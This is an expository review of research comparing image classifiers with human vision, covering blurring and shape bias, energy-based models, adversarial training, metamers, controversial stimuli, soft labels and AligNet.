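Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two other networks enlarge. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink every test image to that size. A picture 64 pixels wide cannot hold a pattern that repeats more than 32 times across it, because each repeat needs at least one light and one dark pixel. In the earlier photograph of a tabby cat, shrinking would keep the stripes, which repeat 20 times, but remove the hairs, which repeat 100 times. Shrinking is therefore a low-pass filter, and Wolff and colleagues suspected that it was the real reason for Imagen's scores.

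They tested the idea on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision-language model that cannot generate images. They left its weights alone and changed only the pictures, either by shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again, or with a Gaussian blur:

| Input to OpenCLIP | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
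| Blurred, width 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |
| *People, for comparison* | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's 0.31, and blurring them brought it halfway from Imagen's score to people's. The blur is fairly mild and would leave the cat's stripes with about 37% of their contrast.

Wolff and colleagues found that filtering raised both scores not only for OpenCLIP but for nearly every model they tried, including convolutional networks. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of three pixels, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Blurring at test time also seems to work better than training on blurred images, which in earlier work left error consistency below 0.2. A network trained on blurred images learns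 to cope with them, which may be why it doesn't fail where people do.

Wolff and colleagues showed that shrinking pictures is enough to produce scores like Imagen's. They did not run Imagen itself on larger pictures, so this is slightly weaker than showing that shrinking caused Imagen's scores. Error consistency seems to need no further explanation, since neither of the other generators did better than CLIP on it.

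Something other than blurring must have raised the shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, perhaps the diffusion noise in the case of Stable Diffusion. Both models received larger pictures than CLIP and still classified by shape more than 90% of the time. They also did better than Imagen on images that contained only fine detail, so they could detect it.

### The learned filter and the limit to blurring

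A Gaussian blur is only one way to remove detail, so Wolff and colleagues had a computer search for the best filter. The filter multiplies each spatial frequency in the image by an adjustable number. They worked out which pattern of right and wrong answers would agree best with people's answers, then adjusted the multipliers, with OpenCLIP's weights frozen, to bring its answers closer to that pattern. Where the ideal pattern included a mistake, they pushed OpenCLIP towards the wrong label to which it already gave the highest probability.

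The search could have produced a filter that favoured any range of frequencies, but the result favoured low ones, and the filtered pictures look the same as blurred ones. The score of 0.38 is probably a little flattering, because the researchers fitted about 12,500 multipliers to fewer than 12,000 images and then tested the filter on those same images. They forced the filter to be smooth and sparse to limit overfitting. In any case, the filter beat the plain blur by only 0.01.

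Shape bias keeps rising as the blur gets stronger, because stronger blur removes more of the texture. But error consistency rises to a peak and then falls, because a heavily blurred model starts to fail on pictures that people recognise easily. OpenCLIP models tend to reach this peak when their accuracy equals people's. For ViT-H-14, this happens at a blur width of about 2.5 pixels, where the model and people both score 72%.

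### More human-like, or only handicapped?

Without blurring, OpenCLIP was too accurate to share many of people's mistakes, so the blur may have increased the overlap simply by lowering its accuracy to theirs.

A short calculation rules out the simplest version of this. Suppose OpenCLIP saw sharp pictures, but randomly chosen right answers were changed to wrong ones until its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Its error consistency, calculated over the whole benchmark as a single test, would drop from 0.28 to about 0.24. Random extra mistakes lower any positive score on average, whatever the two accuracies are, because of how error consistency is defined. So the blur must be causing mistakes on the pictures that people also get wrong. Other handicaps don't do this. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse structure instead of fine detail, accuracy collapsed and error consistency was low. The noise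 that Jaini and colleagues added to ResNet-50's test images did not help either.

Wolff and colleagues think that blurring works because the people in the benchmark also had a blurred view. Human contrast sensitivity depends on how long a picture is shown as well as on how fine its detail is, and when a picture appears only briefly, sensitivity peaks at coarser patterns. The benchmark's pictures were brief and also small, spanning three degrees of visual angle. At that size the cat's hairs would come to about 33 cycles per degree, which is hard for people to see even with plenty of time, whereas OpenCLIP received the hairs at full contrast.

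To test this, the researchers estimated people's sensitivity at 200 milliseconds from measurements published in 1979 and used the resulting curve as the filter. Error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the curve comes from experiments with striped patterns and is independent of the benchmark. They also report that, among Gaussian blurs, one of about 2.5 pixels fits the curve best, but it fits only slightly better than the other widths they plotted, and none fits closely. The error of the fit lies between about 0.46 and 0.51 for all of them, on a scale where sensitivity runs from 0 to 1.

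If the explanation is right, the blur mostly corrects an unfair comparison. It gives the model roughly the picture that people had, and the model then turns out to find the same pictures difficult. That is a real similarity, which the sharper input had hidden. But the model's way of recognising objects has not changed, and this matters most for shape bias. A blurred OpenCLIP names the shape because the texture has largely gone. The children and adults who learned the word "dax" had the toys in front of them, could tell wood from sponge, and still went by shape. (People's 96% on cue-conflict images may owe something to the brief view as well, since they too saw each picture for a fifth of a second.)

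Longer viewing times would be a good test. With unlimited time, the peak of people's sensitivity moves back towards finer detail, and earlier studies found a similar curve in ordinary networks, so a blur should help much less. Wolff and colleagues did not try this because people would make few mistakes, many of them through lapses of attention, and would begin to move their eyes after 200 milliseconds.

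### Varying only the training objective

Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of generative training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the architecture and data fixed and changed only what the network was trained to do.

They used joint energy-based models, which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, introduced as a new way to interpret an ordinary classifier. The idea relies on a gap in the softmax formula. In the earlier example, the scores were 4, 3 and 1. Adding 2 to each of them leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, so the overall level of the scores is free to carry other information. A joint energy-based model uses it to represent how probable the image is:

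$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $z_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. In the example, adding 2 to every score makes the image about seven times as probable. ("Energy" is a term from physics, and low energy means high probability.)

One network can therefore learn both things at once. The probability of an image together with its label splits into two parts:

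$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part is the usual classification objective, $L_D$ when averaged over the training data, and the second is the generative objective, $L_G$. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks to maximise a mixture of them:

$$L = \alpha\, c\, L_G + (1 - \alpha)\, L_D$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, for only discriminative training, to 1, for only generative training. The factor $c$ rescales the generative part so that both parts have a similar influence on the updates to the network's weights. Without it, one part could dominate training whatever the value of $\alpha$.

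$Z$ cannot be calculated because it is a sum over every possible image, so the training procedure compares real photographs with artificial images instead. It takes an image that the network produced earlier and changes it in 20 small, slightly random steps towards higher probability. It then adjusts the network to make real photographs more probable and these artificial images less probable. Training this way is slow and unstable. A single ImageNet network took up to five days, even on compressed versions of the photographs.

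### Six tests of the mixture

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 mixing weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six tests:

| Test | What people did | Best mixing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Judged which of two distorted patches looked more like the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated how shiny 50 computer-generated surfaces looked | 0.5 |
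| CIFAR-10H | Labelled small photographs, sometimes disagreeing | 0.8 |
| Error consistency | Classified the altered images of the model-vs-human benchmark | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape bias | Classified cue-conflict images | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| ClickMe | Marked the parts of a photograph that identify the object | 0.3 |

A mixture of the generative and discriminative approaches did best in every test. The gloss test is the most convincing case because it reverses an earlier conclusion. In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a discriminative one, but the two networks had different architectures. When the architecture was the same, the purely discriminative network predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one. An equal mixture did better than either of them, and better than both networks from the 2021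 study.

The result at the generative end means much less on tests that involve naming objects. A network with a mixing weight of 1 never uses the labels in training, and its last layer keeps its random starting weights, so it was bound to do badly at error consistency, shape bias and CIFAR-10H. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that shape bias rose steadily with the mixing weight. The best weight for that test is in the middle only because they measured distance from people on shape bias and accuracy together.

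The phrase "not too generative" has a deeper problem. A generative classifier of the kind Jaini and colleagues tested learns how probable an image is *given its label*, so it needs the labels. In the split above, learning images and labels jointly means giving the two parts equal weight. The rescaling factor prevents an exact match, but the nearest equivalent of a generative classifier is somewhere in the middle of the range, close to most of the best scores. Read this way, the experiment partly supports the claim that generative classifiers resemble people more closely.

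It is hard to tell how much accuracy the best mixtures lose, because Chang Ortega and colleagues show accuracy at each weight only in graphs. They say that the mixtures generalise well to altered images, but that heavily generative training weakens the distinctions between categories. They also found that compressing the photographs made essentially no difference to the top-1 accuracy of the purely discriminative network. Earlier work suggests some tension between the generative and discriminative objectives. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022), taking more steps to produce each artificial image raised accuracy very slightly but made the generated images worse.

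### Blurring and generative training compared

The two 2026 papers leave little reason to treat Imagen's scores as evidence about the brain. Wolff and colleagues matched or beat Imagen's error consistency without a generator, and the gloss result shows that the effect of a different architecture can easily be mistaken for the effect of a different objective.

Wolff and colleagues conclude that generative training may be unnecessary, while Chang Ortega and colleagues write that human-like vision "appears to require both" kinds of learning. "Require" is too strong, at least for object recognition, since a blurred OpenCLIP reached an error consistency of 0.37 and a shape bias of 96% without any generative training. The best mixtures had a shape bias of about 70% and a lower error consistency than Stable Diffusion, which scored 0.26. Comparing the methods this way is unfair, however, because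 OpenCLIP learned from about two billion captioned images and the mixtures from ImageNet. Wolff and colleagues did not test gloss or perceptual similarity, so their results don't show whether generative training is needed for those.

Generative training and blurring may also work in partly the same way. Chang Ortega and colleagues gradually altered cue-conflict images to raise the probability that each network assigned to them. For mixing weights of 0.3 and above, this faded the fine texture, kept the overall shape and raised shape bias further, much as a blur does. Neither team blurred the input of the 11 networks. If the mixtures lost their lead once every network received blurred images, generative training would look like a slow way to learn to ignore fine detail, whereas keeping the lead would suggest that the objective contributes something a filter cannot.

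## Which changes to an image people and classifiers ignore

Vision scientists use the word invariance for an observer's tolerance of a change to an image, such as a slight blur. If $f(x)$ is an observer's response to an image $x$, and $T$ is some change to the image, the observer is invariant to $T$ when

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

A classifier aligned with human perception ignores the same changes to an image as people do. It can fail by reacting to a change that people don't notice, or by ignoring one that would lead people to label the image differently. More invariance is therefore not always better, since a classifier that answered "cat" to every picture would ignore every change. Engineers have worked mostly on the first failure, partly because attackers can exploit it, and their main remedy only partly helps with the second.

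### Tolerance by design

The earliest attempts built tolerance into the structure of the network, which was modelled on the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' brains. They found that some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar at one angle in one place, while cells they called complex responded to a bar at one angle anywhere in a small area. They proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in neighbouring places.

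Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned this idea into a network with two alternating kinds of layer. In the matching layers, each cell responds when its input resembles a template. A sheet of cells shares one template, so one of them will respond to the pattern wherever it appears. In the pooling layers, a cell responds strongly if at least one matching cell in its area does. When a pen stroke moves slightly, a different matching cell responds, but the same pooling cell still does. The next matching layer detects combinations of these responses, and each pooling layer covers a wider area than the last, until a single cell covers the whole image. Fukushima trained the network on a set of patterns without labels. Each pattern came to activate just one cell in the last layer, regardless of its position or small changes in its shape and size.

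Fukushima also had to choose how closely the input must match a template. A strict setting separates similar patterns but makes the network less tolerant of distortion, so he treated the choice as a compromise.

HMAX, a 1999 model of the visual cortex, changed the pooling cells so that each passes on its largest input instead of combining them all. If four matching cells detect vertical bars in different places, a bar in one of those places might produce responses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. Four poor matches of 0.3 also add up to 1.2, although there is no bar. The largest response is 0.9 in the first case and only 0.3 in the second, so taking the maximum distinguishes one good match from clutter. HMAX also pools over templates of different sizes, which gives it some tolerance to changes of scale.

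*Top-Down Feedback in an HMAX-Like Cortical Model of Object Perception* groups the neocognitron, HMAX and convolutional networks together because they all alternate matching with pooling. Models of this kind tolerate less image variation than people do, according to *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*. But pooling can also make a network too tolerant, because the output records that a feature is somewhere in an area but not exactly where.

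Later designs copied the early visual system in more detail. VOneNet (2020) replaces the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees. The model's filters are based on measurements of real cells, and it adds random noise because real cells respond slightly differently each time. The design is based on the assumption that resembling the visual cortex makes a network more robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found some support for this, since the networks that best matched recordings from monkeys were also harder to mislead.

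Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added an earlier stage that imitates the retina by adjusting for local brightness and contrast. They tested two convolutional networks on small photographs, 64 pixels wide, with damage such as noise and blur. The table gives the gain in accuracy on damaged images as a share of the ordinary network's accuracy:

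| Added front end | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex (VOneNet) | 10% | 3% |
| Retina | 13% | 14% |
| Both | 18% | 21% |

The networks with both stages lost 3% to 4% of their accuracy on undamaged photographs. The gains are modest and don't necessarily make a network more like people. When *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* combined VOneNet's front end with training on blurred images, the front end made no significant difference to how the network handled filtered images or shapes. This may be because the primary visual cortex is itself sensitive to slight changes, since its cells respond to simple features such as edges. *Monkey upload* makes this point and instead aligns networks with several stages of monkey vision.

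### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to mislead a network, are the best-known case of a classifier reacting to something people don't notice. An algorithm makes them with the same calculus used in training, but it adjusts the numbers in the image instead of the network's weights, nudging each one in the direction that makes the correct label less probable. The changes are too small for people to see, but together they can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Random noise of the same size rarely does this, because most of its effects cancel out. Even so, people can sometimes guess how a machine will misread an adversarial image.

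For every photograph, adversarial training looks for the most harmful small alteration and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the original label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the alteration and $L$ for the training penalty. The limit $\epsilon$ is the most that any single number in the image may change. For ImageNet, researchers usually set it to 4/255, or four brightness steps. The inner part of the formula finds the alteration, and the outer part finds weights that withstand it.

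This trains the network to tolerate one kind of change that people tolerate, but only within four steps of a training photograph. The objective does not directly cover larger changes.

This tolerance tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained networks, with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet classifiers had an average top-1 accuracy of 73.1% on unaltered photographs, 8.5 points below ordinary networks with the same architecture. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Attacks still reduced the most robust classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 62.1%.

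The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet classifiers published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while those from 2024, the newest in the ranking, averaged 77.4%. The 8.5-point gap is approximate because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources and did not train matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training.

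### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for the opposite failure in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made model metamers, which are images that differ from a photograph but produce almost the same responses in one layer of a network, and asked people what they saw. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

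Let $a(x)$ be that layer's responses to the photograph. An algorithm starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels of this new image, $x'$, to make the following distance as small as possible:

$$\frac{\lVert a(x') - a(x)\rVert}{\lVert a(x)\rVert}$$

Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they cannot recover a difference it has discarded, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still be able to name the object in the metamer, even if it looks different from the photograph.

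Feather and colleagues showed metamers from ten standard networks to groups of about 20 people, who assigned each image to one of 16 everyday categories. People easily recognised metamers from early stages of the networks, which look much like the original photographs. They did worse with each later stage and were close to guessing by the last, where many metamers look like noise. The networks classified these noisy images about as well as the photographs.

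HMAX and networks trained without labels also failed in this way. Training on stylised images did not make the metamers easier to recognise, so texture bias alone does not explain the failure.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people, whereas training with random alterations of the same size did not. But people still failed to recognise many metamers from late layers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

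In another comparison, two modified AlexNets were equally hard to mislead with adversarial images, but people found one network's metamers much easier to recognise. That network blurred its internal signals before discarding some of their values, which stops fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other had VOneNet's front end. The improvement was mostly in metamers made from the middle layers.

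Other networks were also poor at recognising most of the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that much of what a network wrongly ignores is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that late-layer metamers for single networks remained unrecognisable but images matched to several networks at once could look natural.

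Metamers do not show what a typical image looks like among those a network treats as equivalent, because the search starts from noise and may tend to find strange images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search on standard networks. Other networks recognised the images it produced for late layers far more often than they recognised metamers, even though these images differed more from the original photographs. The comparison did not test people, so it does not establish how well they would recognise the images.

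Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share. Nobody can test this by making a metamer for an individual person, because that would require access to that person's brain responses. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system does not need to have so many.

### Images that make classifiers disagree

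Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced a test that sets two classifiers against each other. A controversial stimulus is an image that the two classify differently, each with high confidence. If the aim is for classifier A to answer $a$ and classifier B to answer $b$, a simple score for an image $x$ is

$$\min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only when both classifiers are confident in their conflicting answers. A person who chooses one label can agree with at most one classifier, so each choice is evidence against at least one of them.

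Ordinary photographs are much less informative, because accurate classifiers agree on most of them. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the type of camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Its answers would resemble people's on such photographs, but it would classify a lion photographed with a phone as a pet.

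The first tests of the method used handwritten digits and very small photographs. Pairs of ordinary networks often assigned different digits to images that looked meaningless to people. A generative classifier best predicted people's answers for the digits, and a joint energy-based model did so for the photographs, but neither fully explained the answers. Images that two adversarially trained networks classified differently were often unrecognisable. Such images show that the networks differ from people, but they provide little evidence of where people would draw the line between a frog and a lion.

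### Sixty people and four robust classifiers

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, solved this problem by using an image generator to make the pictures. They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 71% to 80% on unaltered photographs and from 42% to 62% under attack.

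The generator, BigGAN, turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, a search algorithm tried out settings, kept the ones that worked best, and varied them again. It aimed to minimise

$$-\log p_A(a \mid x) - \log p_B(b \mid x)$$

which is small only when each classifier is confident in its assigned answer. The classes were two land animals (a golden retriever and a lion), a bird, a frog and four vehicles. Eight classes make 56 ordered pairs, the four classifiers make six pairs, and the researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, or 1,008 in all.

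Sixty people then classified the images online. Each person saw 168 of them, with no time limit, and chose between the two classifiers' answers without knowing where the labels came from. They also rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image, which gave 10,080 judgements. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice:

| Predictor | Images used | Agreement |
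|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Made to set it against another classifier | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Made to set it against another classifier | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Made to set it against another classifier | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | Made to set it against another classifier | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four classifiers | Made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
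| 17 further robust classifiers, average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

None of the first four scores differs significantly from the 50% that guessing would produce. The classifiers were still near chance on images that all ten people had classified the same way, so uncertainty among the participants doesn't explain the result. A measure that also accounted for confidence found a weak match for the two convolutional networks (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1).

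A chance-level score of 50% does not measure how far a classifier is from people. On every image, exactly one of the two opposing classifiers gives the answer that a person chose, so the four scores have to average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are. The individual scores can still differ. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences, with realistic variation, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the real experiment no classifier stood out, so none of the four captured people's categories, and the search could find confident mistakes in each.

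The 17 further classifiers are better evidence of that distance, because they were not used to make or choose the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, a little over halfway from the 50% expected from guessing to the 81.3% agreement between two people. They agreed with one another no more than with people, at 67.2%, which fits Feather and colleagues' finding that networks have individual peculiarities. Neither a classifier's size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs nor its robustness significantly predicted how well it agreed with people.

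Even this comparison is not quite fair to the classifiers. The search exploited the weaknesses of four robust classifiers, and the other 17 had similar training, so they may share some of those weaknesses. The search did not target images that people would disagree about.

### A severe test, but not an everyday one

Controversial images are a severe test because an algorithm searches for pictures where the patterns a classifier relies on don't match people's judgement. Reznik and colleagues also searched mostly outside the small neighbourhoods around photographs that adversarial training covers. They think this explains how a network can be robust in the technical sense and still put the boundary between two categories in a different place from where people put it.

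For the same reason, the results don't indicate how often a classifier and a person would disagree about everyday photographs. The main search made 2,688 attempts, each with up to 500 rounds of 22 candidates, so it may have gone through almost 30 million pictures to find about a thousand. The pictures are also unusual because each is a generator's blend of two classes, such as a lion and a container ship. People had to choose one of the two classes even if they would have called the picture neither.

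The experiment included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to make classifiers more human-like. In Golan and colleagues' earlier tests, when an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Feather and colleagues found that the same training made metamers more recognisable. Reznik and colleagues did not test generative classifiers or chat systems, but their search needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so others could run it on any commercial system that provides them.

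## Learning graded similarity and uncertainty from human judgements

A standard training label assigns an image to one class, and all the others count as equally wrong. This leaves out the fact that a wolf is more like a dog than like a truck, and that some photographs are so ambiguous that reasonable people disagree about them. Researchers have tried to include this knowledge in training by recording how people's answers are distributed across the classes, or which objects people find similar. Networks trained on such data match human judgements much better. Some also learn new categories from fewer examples, although only part of that gain comes from the human data.

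### Soft labels

A soft label spreads probability over several classes instead of giving it all to one. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected soft labels for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as dog, cat, ship and truck. They recruited 2,571 people online, who gave 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, with no time limit. They named the dataset CIFAR-10H. They chose small images partly because people rarely disagree about large, clear ones, and collecting 50 answers for an image adds no information if they are all the same.

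To train on soft labels, they used cross-entropy as the penalty. If $q_c$ is the share of people who chose class $c$, and $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for it, the penalty is

$$-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$$

With a standard label, $q_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and this becomes the usual penalty. Suppose instead that 70% of people call a blurry photograph a dog, 28% a cat and 2% a truck. Five imaginary classifiers would fare as follows:

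| Classifier | Dog | Cat | Truck | Penalty with the label "dog" | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Right choice, odd alternative | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.37 |
| Certain of "dog" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Near miss | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Absurd mistake | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.58 |

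The standard label penalises the last two classifiers equally, while the soft label penalises the one that chose "truck" much more. The soft label also penalises overconfidence, so the classifier that is certain of the right answer gets a larger penalty than the one that narrowly picks "cat". The lowest possible penalty is 0.68, which a classifier gets by reproducing people's answers exactly.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with standard labels and once with soft ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of loosely related objects, where a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. The clearer benefit was that the networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

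In a harder comparison, the researchers first trained the networks on 50,000 photographs with standard labels, then continued training on the CIFAR-10H images with various kinds of label. One alternative was mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion. Another averaged people's answers over each category, so that every photograph of a dog had the same soft label. The table gives the penalties for VGG, one of the eight networks. The last column uses standard labels on 2,000 new photographs.

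| Further training | Penalty against people's answers | Penalty on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Standard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One human soft label per category | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| One human soft label per image | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Labels for individual images clearly gave the best match to people. On the new photographs, however, they barely improved on one soft label per category, and for some of the other networks the category labels did slightly better. Most of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from information about which categories resemble each other, such as dogs and cats. Information about which photographs are ambiguous helps mainly in predicting people's answers.

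Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from soft labels in this comparison. Under a simple adversarial attack, soft labels raised average accuracy from about 21% to just under 25%, although two of the eight networks did slightly worse. The main drawback is the number of human answers needed. At 51 per image, ImageNet's training photographs would need about 65 million, most of them unanimous.

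### Prototypes and exemplars

The same answers are useful to psychologists, who have long debated how people represent a category. In a prototype model, people compare an object with a summary of the category, such as its average member. In an exemplar model, they compare it with all the members they remember. If $d$ is the distance between two representations, $\mu_c$ the average of category $c$, and $x_j$ a remembered member, typical versions of the two models measure how well an object $x$ fits the category by

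$$e^{-\beta d(x,\,\mu_c)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j \in c} e^{-\beta d(x,\,x_j)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dividing each category's value by the total over all categories gives the predicted share of people who will choose it. A robin is close to the average bird and a penguin is not, so a prototype model easily explains why people rate robins as better examples. An exemplar model can more easily handle a category with several separate clusters, since the average might fall between them, where there are no members at all.

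Psychologists mostly tested these models on simple artificial shapes because nobody knew how to express a photograph as a short list of meaningful numbers. Neural networks supply such a list. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) fed a convolutional network's representations into both kinds of model and predicted people's categories nearly as well as the reliability of the human data allowed. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) repeated this with more than 500,000 judgements of 10,000 photographs. With sufficiently rich representations, simple prototype models outperformed the exemplar models that had dominated earlier research.

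The result suggests that some of the complexity in exemplar models was compensating for poor descriptions of the objects. It does not settle how people store categories, because a network trained to classify already represents members of the same category as similar, so their average summarises them well.

### The odd-one-out task

Soft labels reveal similarity only where people confuse things. Nobody confuses a clear photograph of a wolf with one of a poodle, so the labels would not show that the two are related. Researchers therefore also ask people about similarity directly, often with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair.

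The largest collection of such choices uses objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The collection contains 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, which is still under half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

A network can take the same test without any further training. If $x_i$ is the network's representation of image $i$, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their representations, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

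$$S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$$

The network's odd one out is the image that isn't in the most similar pair. Softmax converts the three pairs' similarities into a probability for each choice. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example in which most people shown a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. If a model's similarities were 3 for fox and starfish, 2 for fox and cat, and 1 for cat and starfish, it would pick the cat with 67% probability and the starfish with 24%.

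Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the human ceiling is about 67%. By this measure, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scores only 34.8%. Its representation could still contain the relevant information despite this score, because the dot product gives every large number in the representation a large influence, whether or not it concerns something people care about.

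### How AligNet works

The most thorough attempt to give networks a human-like sense of similarity is AligNet, introduced in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). The researchers found that training a network directly on the THINGS choices nearly always made it worse at learning ImageNet classes from single examples. The 4.7 million choices involve only 1,854 images, so the network fitted those images too closely and lost some of what it had learned before. AligNet avoids this problem in three steps.

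The researchers first made a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a vision-language model with about 400 million weights. They kept those weights fixed and fitted only a linear adjustment to its representation, $x' = Wx + b$, so that its odd-one-out choices resembled people's. A penalty limited how much $W$ rearranged images that were already close together. Each person makes a single choice and gives no probabilities, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how people's choices would divide among the three images, and trained on those estimates. The adjustment raised the teacher's score on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

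Next, they used the teacher to generate far more data than they could collect from people. They sorted ImageNet's training photographs into clusters using the teacher's adjusted representation. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers. Triplets drawn completely at random worked much worse.

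In the last step, called distillation, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. If $t_k$ and $s_k$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answer $k$, the penalty, averaged over triplets, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} t_k \ln \frac{t_k}{s_k} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

The first part is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second keeps the student's weights $\theta$ near their original values $\theta^*$, which helps preserve its earlier abilities.

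To separate the effects of these steps, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested a linear adjustment by itself and distillation from a teacher without any human data. The table shows how often each network matched people's choices on THINGS:

| Vision transformer | Original | Linear adjustment only | Distillation without human data | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained on labels | 34.8% | 44.4% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
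| DINOv1, trained on images alone | 46.8% | 56.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
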